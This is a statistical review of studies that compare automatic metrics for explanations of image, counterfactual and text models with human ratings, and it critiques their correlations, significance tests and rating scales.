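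On average, annotators found the explanations easier to understand (3.46 on Q3) than convincing (2.83 on Q1). Q1 and Q2 seem to have measured the same thing, since their averages for each combination of method and classifier differ by at most about 0.02. Annotators who were asked whether they trusted an explanation answered as if they had been asked whether they agreed with it. The scale's instructions encouraged this by defining one star as total disagreement with the annotator's own reasoning and five stars as total agreement. The ratings therefore measure plausibility, even on the question about trust.

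The team used the most common of the five votes as the final rating of each explanation. The kappas in the table overstate how well people agree with each other, because they compare one annotator's votes with final ratings that partly depend on those same votes. Even if five people rated at random, each would correlate at about 0.45 with the average of the five. For Q1, the Spearman correlation between one annotator's votes and the final ratings is 0.84. If the most common vote behaves like an average, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.64 between two annotators. A perfect metric could then reach a correlation of about 0.95 with the final ratings, or put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order. Noisy ratings therefore can't explain a very low correlation between a metric and the ratings in this study, although annotators with less training might agree less.

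### How the metrics compared

In an appendix, Kazmierczak and colleagues report correlations between the ratings and three kinds of metric. The correlations cover only the saliency maps, since the metrics need a number for each pixel. The first metric, faithfulness, is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. They calculated it using four ways of disturbing pixels: black patches, uniform noise, Gaussian noise and ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. The other two metrics are max-sensitivity and sparseness, which they measured with the Gini index.

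The table gives the correlations with Q1. The last column converts them into pairwise agreement, first from Pearson's correlation and then from Spearman's. Higher faithfulness, higher sparseness and lower max-sensitivity count as better.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.111 | 0.077 | 53.5% / 52.6% |
| Faithfulness, uniform noise | 0.037 | −0.036 | 51.2% / 48.8% |
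| Faithfulness, Gaussian noise | 0.036 | −0.032 | 51.1% / 48.9% |
| Faithfulness, ROAD | 0.029 | −0.047 | 50.9% / 48.4% |
| Sparseness | −0.137 | −0.134 | 45.6% / 45.5% |
| Max-sensitivity, uniform noise | −0.262 | −0.326 | 58.4% / 61.0% |
| Max-sensitivity, Gaussian noise | −0.250 | −0.301 | 58.0% / 60.2% |

Faithfulness scores barely predict these ratings. The best version would put about 53 of 100 pairs in the annotators' order. For the other three, even the direction of the relationship is unclear, because Pearson's and Spearman's correlations have opposite signs. This is probably because most maps have faithfulness scores close to zero and a minority have much higher ones. Those few high scores can make Pearson's correlation positive even though Spearman's, which uses only ranks, is slightly negative.

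The tail comes from differences between classifiers. With ROAD, every method averaged between 0.11 and 0.15 on ResNet50, a convolutional network, but only 0.02 on the transformers ViT-B and CLIP. The transformers' scores are most likely low because removing some pixels hardly changes their output, whichever pixels are removed. Across the whole dataset, the metric therefore mainly separates ResNet50 from the other classifiers. Annotators also preferred the maps from ResNet50, which average about 3.1 on Q1, against 2.6 for ViT-B and 2.7 for CLIP. This should have raised the correlation between the metric and the ratings, but Pearson's correlation was still only 0.03.

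Sparseness agreed with human ratings slightly less often than expected by chance, since annotators tended to prefer maps that spread over more of the image. Q3 directly tests the usual assumption that sparser maps are easier to understand. Sparseness has a correlation of −0.08 with Q3, which corresponds to agreement on about 47.5 per cent of pairs.

Max-sensitivity agreed best with the ratings. A high value means an unstable explanation, and its correlations with the ratings are negative, so annotators gave higher ratings to more stable maps. They would have preferred the more stable of two randomly chosen maps about six times in ten, which is roughly a quarter of the way from chance (50 per cent) to the estimated ceiling (90 per cent).

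### Weak but significant

Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics correlates significantly with the ratings, but 77 of the 84 correlations in their appendix have a p-value below 0.05. The smallest p-value, for max-sensitivity and Q1, is 4 × 10⁻²⁸⁰. They may have meant that the correlations are weak, as they say elsewhere in the appendix. That is fair for faithfulness and sparseness, but a reader who takes "not significant" literally would think that none of the metrics is related to the ratings, when one clearly is.

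The p-values are far too small. They imply that the calculation treated around 17,000 maps as independent for faithfulness and sparseness, and around 11,000 for max-sensitivity. But the maps come from only 1,000 images, 38 combinations of method and classifier, and 24 annotators, so they are far from independent.

If the intraclass correlation within each of the 38 combinations were 0.2, either set of maps would be equivalent to about 190 independent ones. The best correlation for faithfulness, 0.11, would then have a p-value of about 0.13, while the result for max-sensitivity would remain highly significant. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and shared images and annotators would reduce the evidence further. Still, it shows that, despite p-values like 10⁻⁴⁷, the dataset isn't enough to determine whether faithfulness scores are slightly better than chance.

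### What max-sensitivity may be measuring

The obvious reading of the best result is that people like stable explanations. There are several reasons to doubt it.

The correlation for Q5, where annotators saw how much the explanation changed, is only 0.10 to 0.17. That is about half as strong as for Q1, which concerns a single map. If people were responding to stability, the correlation should be strongest for Q5. It is in the expected direction, since people noticed more change in maps with high max-sensitivity, but Kazmierczak and colleagues found its weakness surprising. Part of the gap may arise because the metric adds random noise to the image, while the annotators compared maps before and after changes such as crops and blurring. The annotators who ranked the questions by difficulty also found Q5 the hardest. But the metric may instead reflect some other trait of the maps, such as clutter,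 that people can see without comparing two versions.

The team also didn't normalise the metric. Max-sensitivity is the size of a difference between two attributions, so doubling every number in a method's maps doubles the method's score. The doubling wouldn't change how a heatmap looks if its colours run from the lowest value to the highest. Scores from different methods are therefore hard to compare, and part of the correlation may reflect which method made the map.

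The published averages support this suspicion. Average max-sensitivity (with Gaussian noise) and the average rating on Q1 correlate at about −0.66 over the 38 combinations of method and classifier. FullGrad, a method based on gradients, received the highest average rating, 3.50, on ResNet50, where its average max-sensitivity was 0.48. EigenGradCAM, another gradient method, received the lowest, 2.00, on ViT-B, where its average max-sensitivity was 2.40. One exception is LIME, which estimates importance by hiding parts of the image. It was among the most stable methods on every classifier but received middling ratings of 2.5 to 3.0.

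Among methods applied to the same classifier, the correlation between the averages is about −0.6 for ViT-B and −0.7 for CLIP, but only −0.3 for ResNet50, so a preference for one classifier doesn't fully explain the pattern. All three figures are uncertain because there are only 11 to 13 methods per classifier.

If the ratings on Q1 have a standard deviation of about 1.2, a rough calculation suggests that differences between the averages of the 38 combinations account for around half of the overall correlation of −0.25. The correlation among maps made by the same method for the same classifier would then be about −0.16, which corresponds to agreement on 55 per cent of pairs. A restricted permutation test, which shuffles the scores within each combination, would give a proper answer.

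Max-sensitivity might therefore help a developer choose a method for a product, if the comparison doesn't just depend on how each method scales its numbers. There is much less evidence that it can identify which of a method's maps are poor.

### Whether annotators favour their own reasons

Kazmierczak and colleagues also asked 15 of the annotators to explain some of the images themselves, by writing what made them recognise the predicted class and drawing boxes around the parts of the image that supported the prediction. The team then checked whether these annotators gave higher ratings to explanations that resembled their own.

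For explanations made of concepts, the automatic metrics agreed slightly with the human ratings. The more words an explanation shared with an annotator's text, the higher its ratings on Q1 to Q4 tended to be. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe this as a bias towards explanations that match people's expectations. This is unsurprising for Q1, which asks about that match, but the same tendency appeared when the annotators judged how easy an explanation was to understand.

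The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. A map's total intensity inside the annotator's boxes did not correlate with the ratings, but its intensity outside the boxes, its overall intensity and its entropy (how spread out it is) all did. The annotators may have responded more to the general look of a map than to whether it marked the parts they had pointed to. The model the team trained to imitate these ratings also tends to rate large heatmaps higher. However, total intensity inside a box is a crude measure, because it rises with the size of the box and the brightness of the map. The share of the map's intensity inside the box would be a better test.

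If people give higher ratings to explanations that match their own reasons, a faithfulness metric can agree with those ratings only to the extent that the classifier uses the same reasons.

### Distorted photographs

*Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger correlations, one of them in the wrong direction. Its procedure came from tests of television picture quality. The researchers distorted 300 photographs with noise, blur or a change of brightness, gave them to a ResNet50 classifier, and made three saliency maps for each. One came from Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. The other two came from FEM and MLFEM, which use statistics of the network's internal activations.

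Thirty-one people aged 18 to 29 rated the resulting 900 maps from "bad" to "excellent", which took each of them over five hours. They saw each heatmap with its photograph, true class and predicted class. The team excluded two participants whose ratings were far from the rest, then averaged each map's remaining ratings and compared the average with the map's insertion and deletion scores.

| Maps | Spearman, insertion | Spearman, deletion |
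|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| MLFEM | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| FEM | 0.58 | 0.45 |

For insertion, the correlation of 0.61 corresponds to people and the metric putting about 71 per cent of pairs in the same order, far above anything in PASTA. Lower deletion scores are supposed to be better, so a correlation of +0.44 means that people tended to prefer the maps that deletion ranks as worse, and the metric agreed with them on only about 35 per cent of pairs. Yu and colleagues describe both correlations as positive but limited and don't discuss the direction of the deletion correlation.

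If both metrics and the human ratings measured the same quality of the map, the two correlations would have opposite signs. The classifier's confidence could explain why they don't. Suppose the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.3 for another, and each probability falls linearly to zero as a program removes pixels. The deletion scores are then 0.45 and 0.15. If the probabilities also rise linearly during insertion, the insertion scores are the same. The two maps are equally good at finding important pixels, but the first scores three times as high on both metrics.

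The ratings probably rise with confidence too. Classifiers are usually more confident when they are right, and people rated maps of correctly classified photographs much higher (2.9 to 3.2 on average, depending on the method) than maps of misclassified ones (1.9 to 2.1). Average ratings differed between methods by at most about 0.3 points. The correlations also stay high within the maps made by MLFEM alone or by FEM alone. They must therefore come largely from differences between photographs, or between maps of different photographs, rather than from some methods being better than others.

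The instructions contributed to the gap between right and wrong predictions. Participants were supposed to call a map good if it highlighted the object when the classifier was right, or something other than the true object when the classifier was wrong. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, a map that highlights the dog is bad under these instructions, even if it accurately shows which pixels led to the mistake. Faithful explanations of errors can therefore get low ratings.

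Yu and colleagues calculated the correlations over correctly and wrongly classified photographs together, so the size of this effect is unknown. The classifier's confidence alone would be easy to use as a sentinel metric for this study. If it also correlated with the ratings at around 0.6, the insertion result would not be evidence that insertion measures how good a map is.

Comparing only maps of the same photograph would be even better, because confidence is the same for all of them. The study has three maps for each of 300 photographs, which gives 900 such pairs. 900 independent pairs would be enough to detect agreement of about 55 per cent, but the three pairs from each photograph share maps, so they contain somewhat less information.

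## Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Most metrics for counterfactuals measure the distance from the changed input to the original, to real data or to other classes, on the assumption that people prefer small and realistic changes. When a counterfactual also serves as advice to someone a model has turned down, researchers call it *recourse* and treat the distance as an estimate of effort.

### Seven common metrics

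Liedeker and colleagues used seven metrics. The two best known are *sparsity*, which counts the features that change, and *proximity*, which adds up the sizes of the changes:

$$\text{sparsity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_i \neq x'_i), \qquad \text{proximity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual and $d$ the number of features. Lower is better for both. Researchers often divide each change by the feature's range in the data to put the features on a common scale. Otherwise, a change in income would far outweigh a change in missed payments.

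The refused loan applicant could meet the bank's risk limit of 0.50 in at least two ways. Plan A is the earlier counterfactual, in which the applicant has no missed payments and a risk of 0.40. Plan B brings debt and income to typical levels, which lowers the risk to exactly 0.50.

| Feature (range in the data) | Applicant | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (8) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Debt (£40,000) | £12,000 | £12,000 | £8,000 |
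| Income (£60,000) | £24,000 | £24,000 | £30,000 |
| Years at address (30) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Sparsity** | | 1 | 2 |
| **Proximity** | | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

Plan A scores better on sparsity, and plan B scores better on proximity. Plan A is useless as advice because nobody can undo a missed payment, but neither metric measures whether a change is possible.

The other five metrics use the training data or the model:

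- *Closeness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the training data, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|x'-x_{(i)}\|_1$. Lower is better. Many papers call this kind of realism "plausibility", although it doesn't involve anyone finding the explanation convincing.
- *Diversity* measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other. With $C$ as the set of changed features, it is the average of $1-\text{NMI}(f_i,f_j)$ over all pairs in $C$, where NMI (normalised mutual information) is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that determine each other. Other papers use the word for how much several counterfactuals for the same input differ.
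- The *oracle score* is $\hat{P}_1(c \mid x') \cdot \hat{P}_2(c \mid x')$, the probability that the model gives to the target class $c$ times the probability from a second, separately trained model. Higher is better.
- The *trust score* is $d_{\text{other}}/d_{\text{pred}}$, the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest examples of any other class divided by its distance to the nearest examples of its own predicted class. Higher is better. It has nothing to do with whether people trust the explanation.
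- *Completeness* is the share of the model's most important features that the counterfactual changes, weighted by importance. If $a_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$ and $T$ the set of features with the largest attributions, the formula is $\sum_{j \in C \cap T}|a_j|$ divided by $\sum_{j \in T}|a_j|$. Higher is better. With the loan attributions of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, plan A scores 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 and plan B scores 0.43.

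Definitions of the metrics vary between papers. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, defines sparsity as the fraction of features changed and bases proximity on straight-line distance. There is also no agreed way to weigh the metrics against each other. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for using any single measure beyond *validity*, which is whether the counterfactual changes the model's output.

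### A comparison on three datasets

Liedeker and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on a different public dataset, to predict mushroom edibility, obesity level (one of seven), and heart disease. A single program generated all the counterfactuals. They chose 30 valid ones for mushrooms and 30 for obesity, in proportions that reflected the spread of metric scores. For heart disease, the program found only 25 valid counterfactuals, so they used them all.

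The 167 participants, recruited online, each rated 12 counterfactuals, four from each dataset. For each one, they rated whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were strongly correlated, with one underlying factor accounting for 74 per cent of their variance, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined rating.

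Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the combined rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it remained significant after correction for testing seven metrics. This correlation corresponds to about 60 per cent of pairs of explanations being in the same order on both measures, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 66 per cent. The correlations for the other six metrics were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

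Results for the separate datasets were very different from each other.

| Dataset | Explanations | Metrics with notable correlations | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | Not significant |

The six or so correlations that would be significant by chance would tend to come in groups, because the five questions overlap and so do the metrics. Proximity and sparsity may be equivalent here, because every mushroom feature in this dataset is a category, such as cap colour or odour. If the team calculated proximity on the usual coding, with a separate column for each category, each changed feature would add the same amount. Proximity would then be a multiple of sparsity, and their two correlations with any one question would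 be a single result.

Still, the strongest mushroom correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 explanations, a correlation of −0.64 has a p-value of about 0.0001, which passes a Bonferroni correction for all 126 tests. The strongest obesity correlation, 0.52, has a p-value of about 0.003 and doesn't pass.

There is also reasonable evidence that the relationship differs between datasets. Diversity correlates negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Even the weakest values in the table, −0.38 for mushrooms and 0.37 for obesity, differ with a p-value of about 0.004, although this doesn't account for diversity having been picked from seven metrics. Opposite correlations cancel out when the datasets are pooled, so a metric with a pooled correlation near zero may still be related to the ratings in some datasets.

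The heart disease result is weak evidence because, with 25 explanations, a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

The design probably weakened all the correlations by narrowing the range of counterfactuals that people rated. The generator searches for small changes that bring the input close to a typical example of the target class, so it rarely produces the large, unrealistic changes that people might rate poorly. If a metric correlates with ratings at 0.5 over a wide range of counterfactuals, halving the spread of its scores reduces the correlation to about 0.28.

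The ratings were also noisy. The combined ratings of the 85 explanations had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale. If participants' ratings of the same explanation had a standard deviation of 0.7 (a guess), differences between raters alone would give the combined ratings a standard deviation of 0.14. Even a perfect metric could then correlate with the combined ratings at only about 0.75.

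The pooled Pearson correlation for the trust score could also be dominated by a few extreme values, because the score is a ratio that becomes very large when a counterfactual is extremely close to training examples of its own class. Rank correlations would avoid this problem. The paper refers to them when describing the oracle score, but the results it reports are Pearson correlations.

### Which way the scale runs

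In the questionnaire, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", so a low number was a good rating. The paper's table of average ratings seems to keep this coding. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes sense if participants mostly found the explanations understandable. On a reversed scale, it would mean that participants mostly found them hard to understand.

Yet Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. This interpretation is right only if they reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a negative correlation with sparsity means that explanations with more changes received lower numbers, which are better ratings on this scale.

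| Result | If a high number is a good rating | If a low number is a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: negative correlations with sparsity and proximity | People preferred fewer, smaller changes, as the metrics assume | People preferred more and larger changes |
| Obesity: positive correlations with trust score and completeness | People preferred explanations with better scores | People preferred explanations with worse scores |
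| All datasets: trust score, r = 0.307 | Agreement on 60% of pairs | Agreement on 40% of pairs |

The paper doesn't mention reversing the ratings and doesn't link to its data or code, so it's unclear whether the ratings were reversed. The results give conflicting evidence. For mushrooms, the negative correlations include the question about sufficient detail. It would be odd if people thought explanations with fewer changes gave more detail, which suggests that low numbers still meant good ratings. For obesity, the published interpretation seems more natural, because a counterfactual with a high trust score is a more typical member of its new class. But reaching the middle of that class may take large changes, which people could find implausible.

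The main conclusion, that agreement is weak and varies between datasets, holds whether or not the scale was reversed, because reversing a scale changes only the sign of a correlation. But it is unclear whether people in this study tended to prefer the explanations that the metrics scored as better or the ones they scored as worse. The only metric that seemed to beat chance across all the datasets may therefore have done worse than chance.

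A sentence describing the coding in the paper would have prevented this. Researchers can also include a few deliberately bad explanations, such as a counterfactual that contradicts itself, and check that these get worse ratings in the final data.

### Predicting ratings from several metrics

Combining metrics did not make them good predictors of human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible subsets of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model, and measured cross-validated R² for each dataset and type of rating. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best but were still worse than guessing the average rating.

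This is only weak evidence that the metrics contain no information. Each model was trained on just 20 or 24 explanations, and a regression on seven metrics overfits badly with so few. Such a regression could be expected to beat guessing the average only if the metrics accounted for about a third of the variance in ratings for the mushroom and obesity data, and almost 40 per cent for heart disease. Metrics that accounted for 10 or 20 per cent would be useful to know about, but they would still usually produce a negative R².

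The team didn't specify how they averaged R², which could also matter. Common software calculates R² separately for each fifth of the data, which here contains five or six explanations. It compares the model's errors with the errors from guessing the average rating of those few explanations, which no model could know in advance. Always guessing the average rating of the training explanations would then score about −0.6 for heart disease and −0.4 for the other two datasets. If the team used this method, the random forests did about as well as guessing the training average.

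The paper's main example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, is also more favourable than most of its results. In this example, random forests had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 subsets, with an average of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.33. The 95 positive values are far from independent, because the subsets share the same metrics and the same 25 explanations. The highest of 127 values would also be high partly by luck. A larger sample might show some predictive value here.

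### Would people follow the advice?

Studies of recourse have asked more practical questions, and the answers depend on the question. For *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted a profile of 16 items, such as their education, job position and hours of teleworking. Two weeks later they received a rejection and five plans for getting the loan approved, which changed anywhere from one item to more than ten. They rated each plan from "Strongly no" to "Strongly yes" on whether it was a reasonable explanation of the rejection and whether they would carry it out.

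In the 1,738 evaluations analysed, neither sparsity nor proximity was related to whether people accepted a plan as an explanation. Some people found small changes hard to believe. One participant, whose plan only replaced a junior college education with a university degree, responded "That's it?" Another gave the highest rating to a plan that changed ten items, including a promotion from employee to president.

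Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. Sparsity and proximity could therefore help distinguish an easy plan from a demanding one, but not help choose between two demanding plans. A single correlation over the whole range of distances would not show where willingness stopped falling.

The result about acceptance might not hold for small changes that would reverse the decision. The study rejected everyone under a hidden rule about the size of the loan relative to income, and it left income out of the plans. Changing one's teleworking hours would have made no difference, so participants who doubted the small plans were right.

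Language models also rate smaller changes more favorably. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), 14 models rated loan plans, and all of them gave lower willingness ratings on average to plans that required larger changes, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.76.

### The choice of pairs

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, measured pairwise agreement directly by asking people to choose between two plans. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each saw 20 rejected loan applications with two plans for each. They chose the plan with better proximity in 64 per cent of cases and the plan with better sparsity in about 69 per cent.

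Both figures are above the 50 per cent expected by chance, although the paper presents them as a failure of the metrics. If the intraclass correlation within each worker's choices were 0.2, the interval for proximity would be roughly 53 to 74 per cent. Even that interval may be too narrow for a claim about new plans, because everyone judged the same 20 pairs.

The pairs weren't a random sample, either. The researchers had also defined a weighted version of proximity, in which changes they considered harder counted for more:

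$$\text{weighted proximity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

The researchers kept only pairs for which weighted and unweighted proximity favoured different plans. Participants chose the plan favoured by the unweighted version 64 per cent of the time and the one favoured by the weighted version the other 36 per cent. The researchers' weights were therefore worse than no weights on these pairs, but this doesn't show how often proximity would match people's choices between plans that weren't selected this way.

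Participants' comments suggested that they disagreed about which changes were hard, so in the main study the team estimated personal weights for 41 people from 25 choices each. In a second session, each person chose between a plan with better unweighted proximity and one with better proximity under their own weights. They chose the latter 80 per cent of the time.

Unweighted proximity therefore matched about 20 per cent of these choices, compared with 64 per cent in the pilot. The formula was the same, but the pilot used pairs that compared proximity with poorly chosen weights, while the main study used pairs that compared it with weights learned from the same people's earlier choices. A metric can look good or bad depending on whether the pairs are chosen because it disagrees with a worse metric or a better one, so random pairs would give a fairer estimate.

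The main study gives good evidence that people differ in which changes they find hard. A formula that uses the same weights for everyone can't reflect this. Participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One participant wouldn't consider any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the weights into a model that first removes unacceptable plans and then picks the one with the best weighted proximity. They report an accuracy of 84 per cent, but with only 32 predictions, 27 of them correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 68 to 93 per cent. They acknowledge that developing the model from the same participants' data may have inflated its accuracy. Weights learned from people's choices also performed best in a benchmark in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic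 Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026), but only with many extra comparisons labelled by language models.

### Close to the original or close to real data

The counterfactual with the best proximity, meaning the smallest change to the input, may not resemble any real case. Making it resemble real data usually requires a larger change, so proximity and resemblance to real data often favour different explanations. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested which kind helps people more.

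Their participants played an online game in which they fed a pack of imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture was. After every second feeding, players saw a counterfactual, a mixture that would have worked better. One group saw the better mixture closest to their own. For the other group, the program could choose only from mixtures in its training data, which the researchers call "computationally plausible". After excluding inattentive players, the team had data from 40 people in the first group and 34 in the second.

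Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the last two of the 12 rounds than those who saw the realistic ones, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the realistic ones to help more. Yet the two groups rated their explanations almost identically. Average ratings of how well they could use the feedback were 3.8 for the closest counterfactuals and 3.6 for the realistic ones. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in ratings, since the 95 per cent interval for this gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.8 points.

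Players knew nothing about alien diets, so they couldn't tell which mixtures were realistic. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that such people may find a counterfactual plausible only because it resembles what they just did. People who know a subject well might notice and dislike unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of management experience. The result therefore supports proximity over closeness for people new to a task, but it may not apply to loans or medicine.

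### What satisfied people in CounterEval

The CounterEval dataset shows that people's satisfaction with counterfactuals can be predicted, although metrics predict it poorly. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 written scenarios, after excluding 10 of the original 206 people. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

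Participants rated each scenario on eight qualities: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability. A linear regression predicted satisfaction from the other seven with an R² of about 0.72 on held-out scenarios. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. A one-point increase in either went with about 0.36 points more satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. Without those two, R² fell to 0.58.

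All seven predictors are human ratings, so this result doesn't show that a metric agrees with people. The same person gave the predictor ratings and the satisfaction rating, one after another, so someone who liked a scenario, or who rated everything highly, would raise all of them together. Testing on new scenarios doesn't remove this effect, because the regression still uses each person's other answers about the new scenario. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the dataset and also trained language models to imitate these raters, acknowledges that people probably judged each explanation as a whole. An R² of 0.72 is therefore much easier to reach with these predictors than with a formula that doesn't use anyone's opinion.

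CounterEval is more useful for showing what the formulas leave out. None of the seven metrics that Liedeker and colleagues tested directly measures feasibility, which is whether a person could realistically make the suggested changes. Sparsity and proximity treat an extra year of age and an extra year of saving as equally easy if the numerical changes are the same. Trust is the belief that the changes would lead to the promised outcome. The oracle score may come closest to measuring this, since it estimates the probability that a second model would also accept the changed input, but people don't see that probability when they rate an explanation.

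Complexity was almost unrelated to the main factor behind the other ratings. People were most satisfied with scenarios they considered neither too simple nor too complex. Sparsity doesn't capture this preference because it always counts fewer changes as better. If people like two or three changes more than either one or ten, the correlation between sparsity and satisfaction could be near zero even when the preference is strong.

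## Ratings of explanations of and in text

An explanation of a text model's output may highlight the words or sentences that mattered, or it may give reasons in writing. Researchers score such explanations automatically by comparing them with ones that people wrote, by removing the highlighted words and rerunning the model, or by checking whether the reasons a language model gives match its behavior.

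### Three kinds of score

*BLEU*, a metric from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that an explanation shares with a human-written reference. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives two good explanations of why a girl in a picture is happy. One is "Because her team just scored a goal". Suppose the reference is the other, "Because she has a big smile on her face". Three of the seven words in the explanation about the goal match the reference ("because", "her" and "a"). Its BLEU-1 score, which counts only single words, is therefore 3/7, or 0.43, and a penalty for being shorter than the reference reduces this to 0.32. Its BLEU-4 score is zero, because BLEU-4 also requires shared sequences of two, three and four words, and there are none.

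Newer metrics allow for paraphrase. *METEOR* can match synonyms, *BERTScore* compares words by their numerical representations in a language model, and *BLEURT* is a language model trained to output a similarity score. For highlighted sentences, the usual score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of highlighted sentences that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference sentences that the system highlighted).

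These metrics can score new explanations without human judges, but they are functionally grounded only in a loose sense because a person has to write a reference for each input. They also ignore the model, so a faithful explanation gets a low score if the model's real reason differs from the one a person would give.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* do involve the model:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

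$p$ is the probability of the model's original prediction, $x$ the full text and $r$ the highlighted words. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.35 without the word "superb" and 0.85 with that word alone. Highlighting "superb" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 (lower is better). The two scores resemble single-step versions of deletion and insertion, and share with them the weakness that a review with words missing is not ordinary text.

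*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes both metrics as widely adopted. But Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that the benchmark that introduced them didn't include human ratings of the explanations. It therefore didn't show how the scores relate to what people think. Similar scores for images barely predicted the human ratings in the PASTA dataset, which is not encouraging.

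Tests of a model's stated reasons change the input and check whether the answer changes. If a language model says it refused a loan because of missed payments, a researcher can change the missed payments, then the income, and see which change affects the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) applied related tests to 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit these explanations. Even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model perform worse, so a changed answer may not show which fact the model relied on.

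### Written explanations compared with a reference

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) studied explanations from volunteers, who described three small diagrams of causes and effects, such as one in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm. Another 56 people rated the descriptions from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers picked descriptions with top marks on both as references.

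Two descriptions of a diagram about the price of a crop show how word overlap can fail as a measure of quality. Raters gave the first, which explained in full sentences how the harvest and subsidies determine the cost, 7 for both qualities. They gave the second, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??", 2 for informativeness. Yet the second had the higher BLEU-1 score (0.28 against 0.18), and the two had equal BERTScores. Only BLEURT was clearly higher for the first (0.51 against 0.30).

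Kayser and colleagues had four models answer questions about images and justify their answers, on three datasets: VQA-X (everyday photographs), e-SNLI-VE (whether a sentence is true of a photograph) and VCR (film scenes that require common sense). Three annotators judged whether each explanation justified the answer, on a scale from "no" to "yes". Each annotator first answered the question themselves, and the team discarded the rating if that answer was wrong. This left 3,566 rated explanations, all for answers that the model had got right.

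The table gives Spearman's correlation between each metric and the ratings, with the approximate pairwise agreement in brackets. The first column of results uses the ratings of informativeness.

| Metric | Clinciu and colleagues | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 (54%) | 0.37 (63%) | 0.14 (55%) | 0.04 (51%) |
| METEOR | 0.09 (53%) | 0.44 (65%) | 0.19 (56%) | 0.11 (54%) |
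| BERTScore | 0.37 (63%) | 0.43 (65%) | 0.19 (56%) | 0.14 (55%) |
| BLEURT | 0.39 (63%) | 0.34 (61%) | 0.21 (57%) | 0.13 (54%) |

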